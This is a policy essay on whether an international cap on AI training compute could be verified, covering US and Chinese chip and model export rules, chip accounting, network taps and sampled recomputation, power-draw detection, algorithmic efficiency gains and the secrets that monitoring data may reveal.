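| Model | Parameters | Public weights | Effect of the draft |
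|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion | Yes | Public version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Yes | Public version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Exempt, despite a top-ten rank |

An official with access to the weights can easily count parameters, but DeepSeek's model shows that a smaller model can still be among the best. A ranking is closer to what the government cares about, but it depends on which tests are used, and a model can drop out of the top ten because a competitor releases a better one. The compute test would have missed OpenAI's GPT-5, if Epoch AI's rough estimate is right.

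The draft's tests for AI agents try to measure ability directly. One covers agents that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the work and at least 90% success on the steps. Another covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once, subject to limits on speed and consistency. But a company that judges its own product could pass or fail the 90% mark by choosing different tasks.

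The draft also bans exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, but requires a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. A general-purpose model may both generate malicious code and find vulnerabilities.

On remote access, China's approach is nearly the opposite of Lutnick's. The spokesperson said that offering foreigners a restricted model through an app or a programming interface would not count as exporting the model's technology, but installing it on a foreign customer's machines would. A company could get an automatic licence to run the model on its own cloud abroad or to publish AI technology as open source. Foreign developers could still collect a model's answers for distillation, and could sometimes download the model itself. The draft would restrict private sales of advanced technology far more than the spread of the models' capabilities.

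### Controlling the chips

The American rule of November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls physical equipment. This interim rule took effect on publication on 19 November and covers chips going to data centres outside the United States. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centres already doing so had 90 days to obtain a licence.

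Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended export controls to model weights. The government never enforced that rule, and the bureau dropped it while tightening its controls on hardware, which is easier to trace than weights.

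But the new rule also regulates who uses the chips and for what. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving any of them, so the bureau requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. That information is easier to hide, through a shell company, than a data centre is. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, so officials have to distinguish these from other uses. An official can count the chips from outside the racks, but needs other evidence to identify the customer and the use.

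### What a rival could verify

Like the Wassenaar controls, these measures don't limit what the country imposing them may build or keep. Anthropic kept its weights throughout June, and the letter didn't stop its American staff from using them or training a stronger model. A Chinese official could see that the public service had gone offline, but not who inside the United States was still running the model.

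China's threshold of 10^26 FLOP could serve as a training cap, since it falls within the range of earlier proposals. But under Announcement No. 48, a Chinese company reports to the Chinese government, and only when it wants to export. An American inspector would learn nothing about a large model that its developer did not export.

If the two governments ever agreed to a training cap, inspectors could start with Chinese registrations and American records of chip sales. But for now, the chip rule gives Chinese companies a reason to hide any advanced chips they obtain despite it, and inspectors would need to find those chips to enforce the cap.

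## How could computing power be checked in place of capability?

Chips lack the properties that make exploits and model weights hard to count. Each new chip has to be made in a specialised factory and costs about as much as the last one. A chip also works just as well after an inspector has seen it. Several thousand chips need a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity. Harack, Trager and colleagues argued in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that chips are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because chips are physical.

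Chips also come from few suppliers. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. A handful of factories, most owned by Taiwan's TSMC, make nearly all of those chips.

Two papers from 2023 developed this into a plan for verification. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* compared the task with nuclear inspection. Baker concluded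 that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. That preparation included developing ways to check hardware without exposing secrets.

### How many chips does a training run need?

A chip that peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in China's draft export rules, takes about 2.9 million chip-days (one chip working for one day). The table compares this run with two smaller ones.

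| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-days | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 289 days | 79 years | 7,900 |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days | 79 |
| 10^22 | 289 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 1 |

The smaller runs matter because some proposals set their limits that low. In 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training above 10^22. Both figures match the lowest in *How to Catch a GPU*'s comparison of proposals.

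A low limit on training computation leaves a margin for methods that get more out of each operation, but it also means inspectors have to find smaller groups of chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips need roughly 13 megawatts before cooling, which takes a dedicated electricity supply. A hundred chips need about 130 kilowatts, roughly what a large office building uses. If the limit were 10^22 FLOP, a single chip, small enough to keep under a desk, could reach it within a year.

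Baker later co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based partly on interviews with 18 experts. It covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the draft treaty's threshold for a ban. A government could still make its own companies obey the lower limits, but a rival would struggle to check that they did.

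### Counting the chips

To check the training cap, an inspector could start with a sum like the one for missiles:

unaccounted chips = made or imported − found at declared sites − exported or destroyed

Inspectors would need production and sales records, and the right to visit factories, warehouses and data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already combines records of nuclear material with inspections, cameras and satellite images. However, visits take a lot of labour, and an inspector who comes twice a year doesn't know what happens between visits.

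The count also has to be very accurate. Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors can't account for 1% of them. Those 10,000 chips could complete a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in 289 days. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, the inspectors would have to account for all but 78 chips.

Chips are hardest to trace once they have left the factory. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes smuggling as large-scale and assesses whether chips could report their location. One method times a chip's replies to a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

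Nvidia has built a tool for tracking the location of chips, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company will require location checks from specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. Nvidia hasn't said when. CSET estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so an inspector could see that a chip had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not which building it was in. If someone disconnects a chip from the internet, it sends no replies, and the inspector learns only that it is missing.

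The small number of chip suppliers is less useful for checking a rival that makes its own chips. China makes some AI chips itself, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's sales records.

### Looking for undeclared sites

If chips are missing from the count, a verifier has to look for the sites that hold them. Harack and colleagues expect each state to use its own satellites and intelligence to track, in broad outline, a rival's investment in chips and power. States can do this now, without access to the rival's territory. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement, and relies mainly on people to find hidden sites.

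It describes three ways to do this. A whistleblower programme would protect and reward staff who report violations. Inspectors could interview employees and compare their stories. Intelligence agencies could recruit spies and intercept messages. None of these needs new technology, and states have long experience with all three, but how well they would work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. More people would know about a secret cluster of 10,000 chips, which needs builders, electricians and engineers, than about an exploit, which an agency can keep among a few officers.

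A careful cheat would spread its chips across many sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that developers will be able to train a large model this way with little loss of efficiency. A cheat could then split 10,000 chips evenly among 100 sites, each drawing no more power than an office block. Satellite pictures would be of little use in finding them, so inspectors would depend on an accurate chip count or an informer.

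### Recording what the declared chips do

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether any are training a model above the cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three technical ways to do this.

| Method | What it records | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | A log of what the chip ran | A chip that both sides trust | Existing chips may be insecure and need replacing |
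| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Monitoring devices that both sides have vetted | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Meters in the data centre and a separate trusted cluster for analysis | Someone has to work out how much power each kind of job should use |

The sensors are mainly a check on the other records. If a site's meters show enough power for 10,000 busy chips but its records account for only 8,000, the inspector can ask what the rest were doing. These technical methods and the three that rely on people make up the paper's six layers. Once fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The paper warns that, for now, a determined state could probably get round the technical layers.

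A network tap is the easiest of the three to add to an existing building. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can place one where the data centre connects to the outside world or between machines inside it. In June 2026 Cankaya published the most detailed design so far for a complete verification system in a MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

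Cankaya assumes that neither government will ever trust a chip the other supplies. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no parts for an inspector to notice. Engineers spent three decades trying to build nuclear inspection electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

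The design therefore uses glass for the parts that both sides have to trust. An optical splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that a signal entering through one leaves through two. It contains no electronics that could hide anything, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

Splitters would send the inspector's tap a copy of everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. The tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each slice of traffic, and only the hashes leave the building. To confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else, the operator gets a copy of the hashes and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest listing what each slice contains, such as an answer to a customer. The inspector can't learn the contents from the hashes, but the operator can't change the record later without being detected.

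All this requires more access than a cable tap alone. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the cables, the outer perimeter, any suspicious radio or sound signals, everyone who enters the building and every device they touch. Inspectors would also examine randomly selected components. Nobody outside would see the model weights, but a foreign government would permanently have sensors, and perhaps guards, at the site.

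A system for companies that have some trust in their auditor can be simpler. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every job with its user, chip type, running time and purpose. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. The aim is to check how a company divides its compute. In their example, the share used for research to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20% under a slowdown.

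Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They argue that further measures could reduce the error to about 6% even under that pressure. For 10,000 chips running over 289 days, a 6% error is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That would matter little for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but it is six times the draft treaty's limit for a ban.

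### Repeating a sample of the work

A manifest is only the operator's claim. To test it, the inspector in Cankaya's design picks some of the stored hashes at random and sends them to the operator, who must bring the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre. At least three sets of computers there repeat the computation, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They release a verdict only if they all agree, and it contains as little as possible, such as the hashes of any slices that broke the rules. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check.

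Random sampling means that the computers have to repeat only a small part of the work. If each check reliably spots a false record when it lands on one, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of the work that the records misdescribe and n is the number of checks. If 1% of the work is false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching it and 300 have a 95% chance. Cankaya and *If you can't trust then verify* both stress that the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

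That is true when the inspector wants to rule out cheating that uses a given share of a country's compute, but a training cap limits a fixed amount. A forbidden run takes up a smaller share when the country has more chips. At the rate in the earlier calculation, a million chips perform about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP is about 0.8% of that, so about 380 checks would have a 95% chance of landing on it. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 38,000 checks, and one of 10^22 about 3.8 million. Spread over a year, 3.8 million checks is about 10,000 a day, and *If you can't trust then verify* describes a hypothetical scheme with thousands of checks daily. Low thresholds therefore make counting the chips much harder, but sampling remains practical.

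Sampling can also give early warning. If a state runs the hidden 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 of the million chips, that work makes up 1% of each week's total. With 300 checks a week, the inspector would have a 95% chance of finding it in the first week, more than nine months before it finished. Cankaya argues that this favours the inspector, because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to escape every check. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, detection only has to be likely enough to deter cheating.

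Repeating an AI computation exactly is hard because computers round off as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. AI chips split up their sums in ways that depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. Cankaya proposes recording all three. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is small. He has shown that software can reproduce the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but describes the program as a proof of concept that is not yet efficient.

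When two computers still produce different results, *Verde* (2025) gives a way to find which is wrong. The procedure narrows the discrepancy to one step of the training run, then to one operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and software can have bugs. If the two governments excuse every mismatch as a fault, either could cheat without being caught, but treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement through false alarms. Cankaya says the parties must agree in advance on steps to establish whether a mismatch came from a fault or from cheating, but leaves those steps for others to design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says researchers also still need tests to detect whether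 an operator has written code and data specially to make the sampled parts look innocent.

### Inference first, training later

Cankaya's design suits inference better than training, which seems a serious drawback for a training cap. A few hundred chips can run a model for customers largely independently of the rest of the data centre, and the traffic in and out is mostly text. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so inspectors would have to put one perimeter around the whole cluster or tap the internal cables, which carry far more data. To repeat part of the run, they might need to take over the entire data centre and restart from the last saved copy of the weights.

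*If you can't trust then verify* speculates that new training methods could help with verification. Some let separate groups of chips exchange results only occasionally, so an inspector could repeat one group's share of the work. The same methods also make it easier to spread a secret training run over many small sites.

However, inspectors may not need to check training fully everywhere to enforce the cap. If an operator declares that most of its chips do only inference, inspectors can test that claim by recomputing a sample of the answers. Any work they can't reproduce as inference, including hidden training, becomes suspect. They could then concentrate their slower and more intrusive methods on the few clusters declared for large training runs.

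### Closing the other ways out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps record only what passes through them, so a dishonest operator could get around them by sending data by radio or along the power lines, or by having someone carry out a disk. The method also doesn't cover undeclared clusters.

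Cankaya recommends enclosures, power-line filters and radio jamming to limit hidden channels. He doesn't think inspectors need to block every signal, and considers it much more achievable to keep these channels below kilobit-per-second speeds. At one kilobit per second, sending out a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 710 years. But the same channel carries about 125 characters of text a second, which is enough for an operator to ask a hidden model for an exploit and receive the answer, though not to serve thousands of users.

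Data can also leak inside permitted traffic, for example through small changes to the wording of answers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to measure how much data could leak like this. The inspector repeats a permitted computation and checks how well it predicts each word of the recorded output. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain.

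An operator could also hide weights inside the cluster until it was ready to break the agreement. To prevent this, the inspector can fill a machine's memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of that data. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly, it has no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their disks.

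Speed matters because a machine could pass the check without storing the random data itself, by fetching it from another server. A machine can read its own memory in about 100 billionths of a second, but fetching data from another server takes 10 to 20 times as long. As far as Cankaya knew in June, nobody had shown that a device on the network could detect the difference.

### What existed by late 2026

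Much of the equipment is ordinary. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 network devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its traffic, and telephone companies use taps for legal wiretaps. But these systems don't have to work in a building owned by a hostile government. Cankaya's design is a plan, and some of its parts don't exist, including a device that would remove hidden signals from network traffic using fixed circuits, with no software for an attacker to alter. The closest existing device is a network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed.

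Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method that checks an AI model's answers while tolerating small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on power analysis and has run early experiments on wiping memory.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing such mechanisms against attackers. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This should produce better evidence than a developer's own demonstration, because the people looking for weaknesses decide what to test. Amodo's account of the two projects describes how they work but gives no results from either. Success on a few racks would not show that the method works across a data centre with thousands of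 chips, or against a government that controls the site.

Researchers have tested one alternative to the sealed room, the zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic method lets an operator prove that a computation took place as declared without revealing the data. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to produce such a proof for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Three hundred proofs would take that chip nearly three days, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as that model. Cankaya therefore treats these proofs as a backup until they require less computing time.

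### How long would it take, and what would it cost?

The estimates differ widely, partly because they refer to different things.

| Approach | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | Possible now | A lot of labour |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*) | Some assurance with relatively little preparation | Little new technology |
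| Checks on computations in data centres (Harack and colleagues) | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort | Major investment |
| Taps and sealed audit rooms (Cankaya) | Weeks or months to deploy | Under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |

Cankaya's figures are targets he thinks a system must meet to be acceptable, not measurements of an existing system, and they leave out the research that has to come first. Harack and colleagues include that research, and their plan calls for new monitoring hardware and a special data centre that both sides have verified, so the two estimates are closer than they look. At $30,000 per chip, a 10,000-chip cluster would cost $300 million, and Cankaya's targets would allow $3 million to $30 million for monitoring it. That should cover a room of audit computers, which he thinks could be as small as three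 server racks, but probably not permanent guards at hundreds of small sites.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) suggests that a treaty to pause training today, before the verification technology is ready, would probably mean shutting data centres down. The survey is by David (in Somerville), a blogger who isn't an expert and relied heavily on AI for research. Satellites and visiting inspectors could check this cruder limit, since an idle data centre draws little power and gives off little heat. But the owners couldn't use the chips for anything else, including serving customers. On this view, the taps and audit rooms are mainly meant to let the data centres switch back on.

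## Does compute stay a good measure, and what does monitoring it reveal?

Vaynman and Volpe end *Dual Use Deception* by predicting that AI, like cyber weapons, will defeat arms control. They expect military AI systems to look just like civilian ones except deep in the source code, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell its purpose. They also expect AI to spread so widely through the armed forces and the economy that governments would refuse this access for fear of exposing other weapons or commercial products.

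The forecast concerns AI systems and what people use them for. A training cap applies earlier, while developers are still training the model in a data centre. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies Vaynman and Volpe's theory to each stage of a model's development. A finished model is hard to classify as civilian or military, since one built for medical diagnosis could also help to sort casualties on a battlefield. The data, algorithms and compute used to build it can serve both purposes too, but Hickey thinks compute offers the best prospect of telling civilian from military use.

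An inspector checking the training cap wouldn't need to tell a model for hospitals from a model for an army, because the cap applies equally to both. The inspector only has to recognise a large training run. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) offers some evidence that this is possible. The researchers recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector, tested each time on a disguise it had not seen, still caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four. Training may be harder to identify in a data centre with thousands of chips.

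The detection problem that Vaynman and Volpe foresaw therefore mostly disappears, provided the agreement doesn't exempt civilian work. The new problem is that inspectors may count compute correctly but learn less and less from the count about what a model can do. The disclosure problem remains almost unchanged because, as Daley points out, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

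### More capability from the same compute

Scher and Thiergart describe compute thresholds as a proxy. They write that an agreement would ideally restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), but that the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that even a perfectly verified compute limit would need separate analysis to show that it reduced the danger.

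Better algorithms are the main long-term threat to a cap because their effects accumulate. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows what would happen to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, again assuming H100 chips running at 40% of peak performance.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
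| 0 | 10^26 | 2.9 million | 7,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 320,000 | 880 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 107,000 | 290 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 36,000 | 98 |

After two years, a developer could build the same model with a ninth of the compute that a 10^26 FLOP cap allows. After three years, the training run would need slightly less compute than 2,000 chips can provide in two months, which is about the smallest job that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers.

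The true rate is uncertain, partly because there is no single measure of performance, as Hickey notes. By Epoch AI's rough figures, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute, but some of that saving may have come from distillation. Roodman finds that the cost of a given level of performance falls thirteenfold a year, but that includes other savings, such as cheaper chips. Neither number measures the effect of better algorithms alone, but threefold doesn't look like an extreme assumption.

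A compute cap would still slow progress. Hickey cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models doubled about every ten months from 2015 to 2022, or grew 2.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and each operation also became three times as productive each year, effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year. Under a fixed cap it would grow only threefold, which is 57% of the uncapped pace on a logarithmic scale. The cap would slow progress less if algorithms improved faster.

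More inference compute can improve a model's performance without any new training. In tests by Kelly and colleagues at Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash did far better when it reasoned for longer. Negotiators could limit inference too, but monitoring it would expose more secrets than monitoring training, because AI companies sell inference and armed forces would use it from day to day.

Spreading a run over many sites makes its total compute harder to add up, though the run still needs just as much. If ten companies each perform a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run, none of them exceeds the cap alone. The agreement would have to count the run as a whole, and inspectors would have to connect its parts across companies and perhaps countries. Daley calls this a problem of accounting and attribution, distinct from finding a secret cluster.

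Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. A reduction to one third would have the same effect as one more year of better algorithms in the table. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it helps followers catch up more than it helps the leader advance.

### Lowering the cap

To keep covering the model in the table, negotiators would have to lower the cap from 10^26 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. Each cut would bring in more sites because, as *How to Catch a GPU* explains, inspectors must monitor every combination of chips that could exceed the cap. By the fourth year, that would include a hundred chips in an office building. Inspectors would have to visit universities and businesses that have no interest in frontier AI but have secrets of their own.

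The parties could instead set a low cap at the start. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, would take a little over four years to become as permissive as a cap of 10^26 FLOP is today. Until then it would also forbid many runs that nobody is worried about.

Regular revision would avoid that, but both governments would have to agree to each change. The Wassenaar members took four years to exempt bug reports that officials had never meant to control. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls 81-fold in four years.

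An automatic schedule would save the governments from renegotiating, but they would have to guess the rate in advance. If they assumed a threefold yearly fall and the true figure was fivefold, the cap would be 4.6 times too high after three years. If the true figure was twofold, it would be 3.4 times too low. A joint technical body could correct the schedule over time, but it would need to know about improvements that companies keep secret.

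Governments could also restrict research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that such research appears harder to detect than the activities that past treaties limited, because it needs relatively few chips and its other inputs have no notable physical footprint. Monitors could read the scientific literature, as the IAEA does for nuclear research. Some people who defied a ban might publish their results for ideological reasons, but a secret government laboratory would not. For inspectors, looking for a forbidden algorithm would be much like looking for an exploit.

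### What usage records give away

If a company's records show 10,000 H100s training for 29 days and then going idle, an analyst could infer that the company had just finished a run of about 10^25 FLOP, and might guess when its next model would appear. According to Daley, a series of summary reports may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. A military planner would also want to know how quickly a rival can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

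The other side can learn more by combining the records with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. It can also store the records and analyze them again years later with better AI, so a government deciding what to share has to consider what that later analysis might reveal.

Power readings can reveal a secret while leaving the treaty question open. In the H200 experiment, five seconds of readings usually showed what kind of work the chip was doing. They are much worse at showing how much work it has done, which is what the training cap limits. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, define a quantity β (beta):

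β = largest hidden computation the power record cannot rule out ÷ most the machine could do in its declared number format

Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst-case β of 1.16, so the power record alone could not rule out hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips handle some number formats faster than others. A schedule designed to defeat the meter hid work equal to at least 0.41 of declared capacity. When the researchers assumed the tightest restrictions on the operator and an inspector able to repeat the declared work under known conditions, β fell to 0.059. Better assurance about total compute required the operator to disclose more information and accept more restrictions.

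### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should use technical means to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He doesn't think a promise to ignore other secrets is enough.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although the intermediate-range missile treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons they gave off. The paper finds no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. A compute total is much simpler to report, and Cankaya's hashes and sealed audit rooms are meant to report it while revealing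 little else.

Daley also cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which demonstrates a way to measure and reduce information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He cautions that the results don't show that leaks could be filtered across a whole monitoring regime facing a hostile state. He wants the technical body to test how much leaks when inspectors combine the answers to many questions, since each answer might be harmless alone.

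MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead requires its joint technical body to pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China without filtering, and each government runs its own verification effort. Neither government then has to trust the joint body's analysts, but each receives information from which it could draw the inferences that worry Daley.

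### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that these problems worsen one another. A state that fears what analysts might infer will share less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Better analysis can remove some of that doubt, but it also extracts more secrets from the data the state still shares. The inspected state then assumes the worst about future access just as the other side asks for more.

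Coe and Vaynman's model can represent this. In the earlier example, deterring cheating required a 60% chance of detection, and the inspected state would tolerate enough access for a chance of up to 75%. If the inspectors' new software could extract more secrets from the same records, the state might tolerate only enough access for a 55% chance. That is below the required 60%, so the agreement would become impossible even though the inspectors' tools had improved.

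But better tools, such as the neutron detector, have also made agreements possible. The detector showed which missile was which without revealing much else, whereas software that searches raw usage logs finds secrets along with violations. A program that ran inside a sealed room and reported only whether the rules were broken would be more like the detector. Daley's argument therefore applies mainly to plans that send detailed records to a rival. He offers it as a warning and cites no measured case from AI.

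False alarms could start the same cycle. The LessWrong essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes resolving them by disclosing more at each stage, so an honest operator with a faulty machine might reveal far more than it planned.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven shows why measurement alone can't settle such questions. Suppose, for illustration, that seismometers record 50 doubtful events in a year and five are secret tests. If inspectors choose events at random, three visits have a 28% chance of finding at least one test and seven have a 55% chance. A seismologist can calculate these chances but can't say which is high enough, because that depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do and what else the inspectors might see during their visits.

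Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes the argument over exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containing the explosion. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test this way and what a state would suffer if caught.

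Daley expects the same dispute over a training cap. The parties would have to decide how large a secret run the system must catch, how quickly and with what probability. An opponent of the agreement can always describe another way to cheat and demand that inspectors rule it out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level is meant to detect active deception, using short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware. The scale's designers say its highest levels are not yet feasible, so insisting on them now would amount to refusing an agreement.

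Daley proposes making such disputes more honest by testing the evasion claims under conditions agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication. A trusted panel could keep sensitive methods secret and publish its conclusions with margins of error. Seismologists did something similar in the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that governments later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need a much faster version, with short cycles that the parties can revise.

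### Koonin's case against a treaty

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues that there can be no IAEA for AI. Making nuclear weapons takes large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded them for a time. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. In his view, AI leaves nothing comparable. He writes that a developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", and says that anyone can buy the chips, researchers publish the methods, and people can copy the finished models in seconds.

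Koonin is right about finished models and small training runs. He says, for example, that nobody could distinguish training a model with 70 billion parameters from running a weather forecast on the same rented machines. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training his model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 500 chips running for a year. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow a run 16 times as large, so inspectors wouldn't be looking for his model.

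His comparison with biology also supports the opposing argument. He counts DNA synthesis as a chokepoint because suppliers can screen orders, but rejects chips as one because they are commercially available. DNA synthesis is commercially available too, and chip exporters and data centres must already investigate their customers under the American rule of November.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the strongest answer to Koonin because it covers only projects that run thousands of chips for months and doesn't try to police small developers. Its approach doesn't rely on a signature visible from orbit. Staff can report a secret project, and meters and network taps inside a declared data centre can record what the chips do. The H200 experiment suggests that a probe next to the chip can often detect training, even if nobody outside the building could. Harack and colleagues also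 found that verification is achievable under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

These answers depend on equipment that engineers have yet to build or test against a determined state. They also depend on frontier training continuing to need large amounts of compute. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a model that takes 7,900 chips running for a year to train today would take about 100 in four years. An ordinary office could hold that many, and Koonin's description would fit the model much better.

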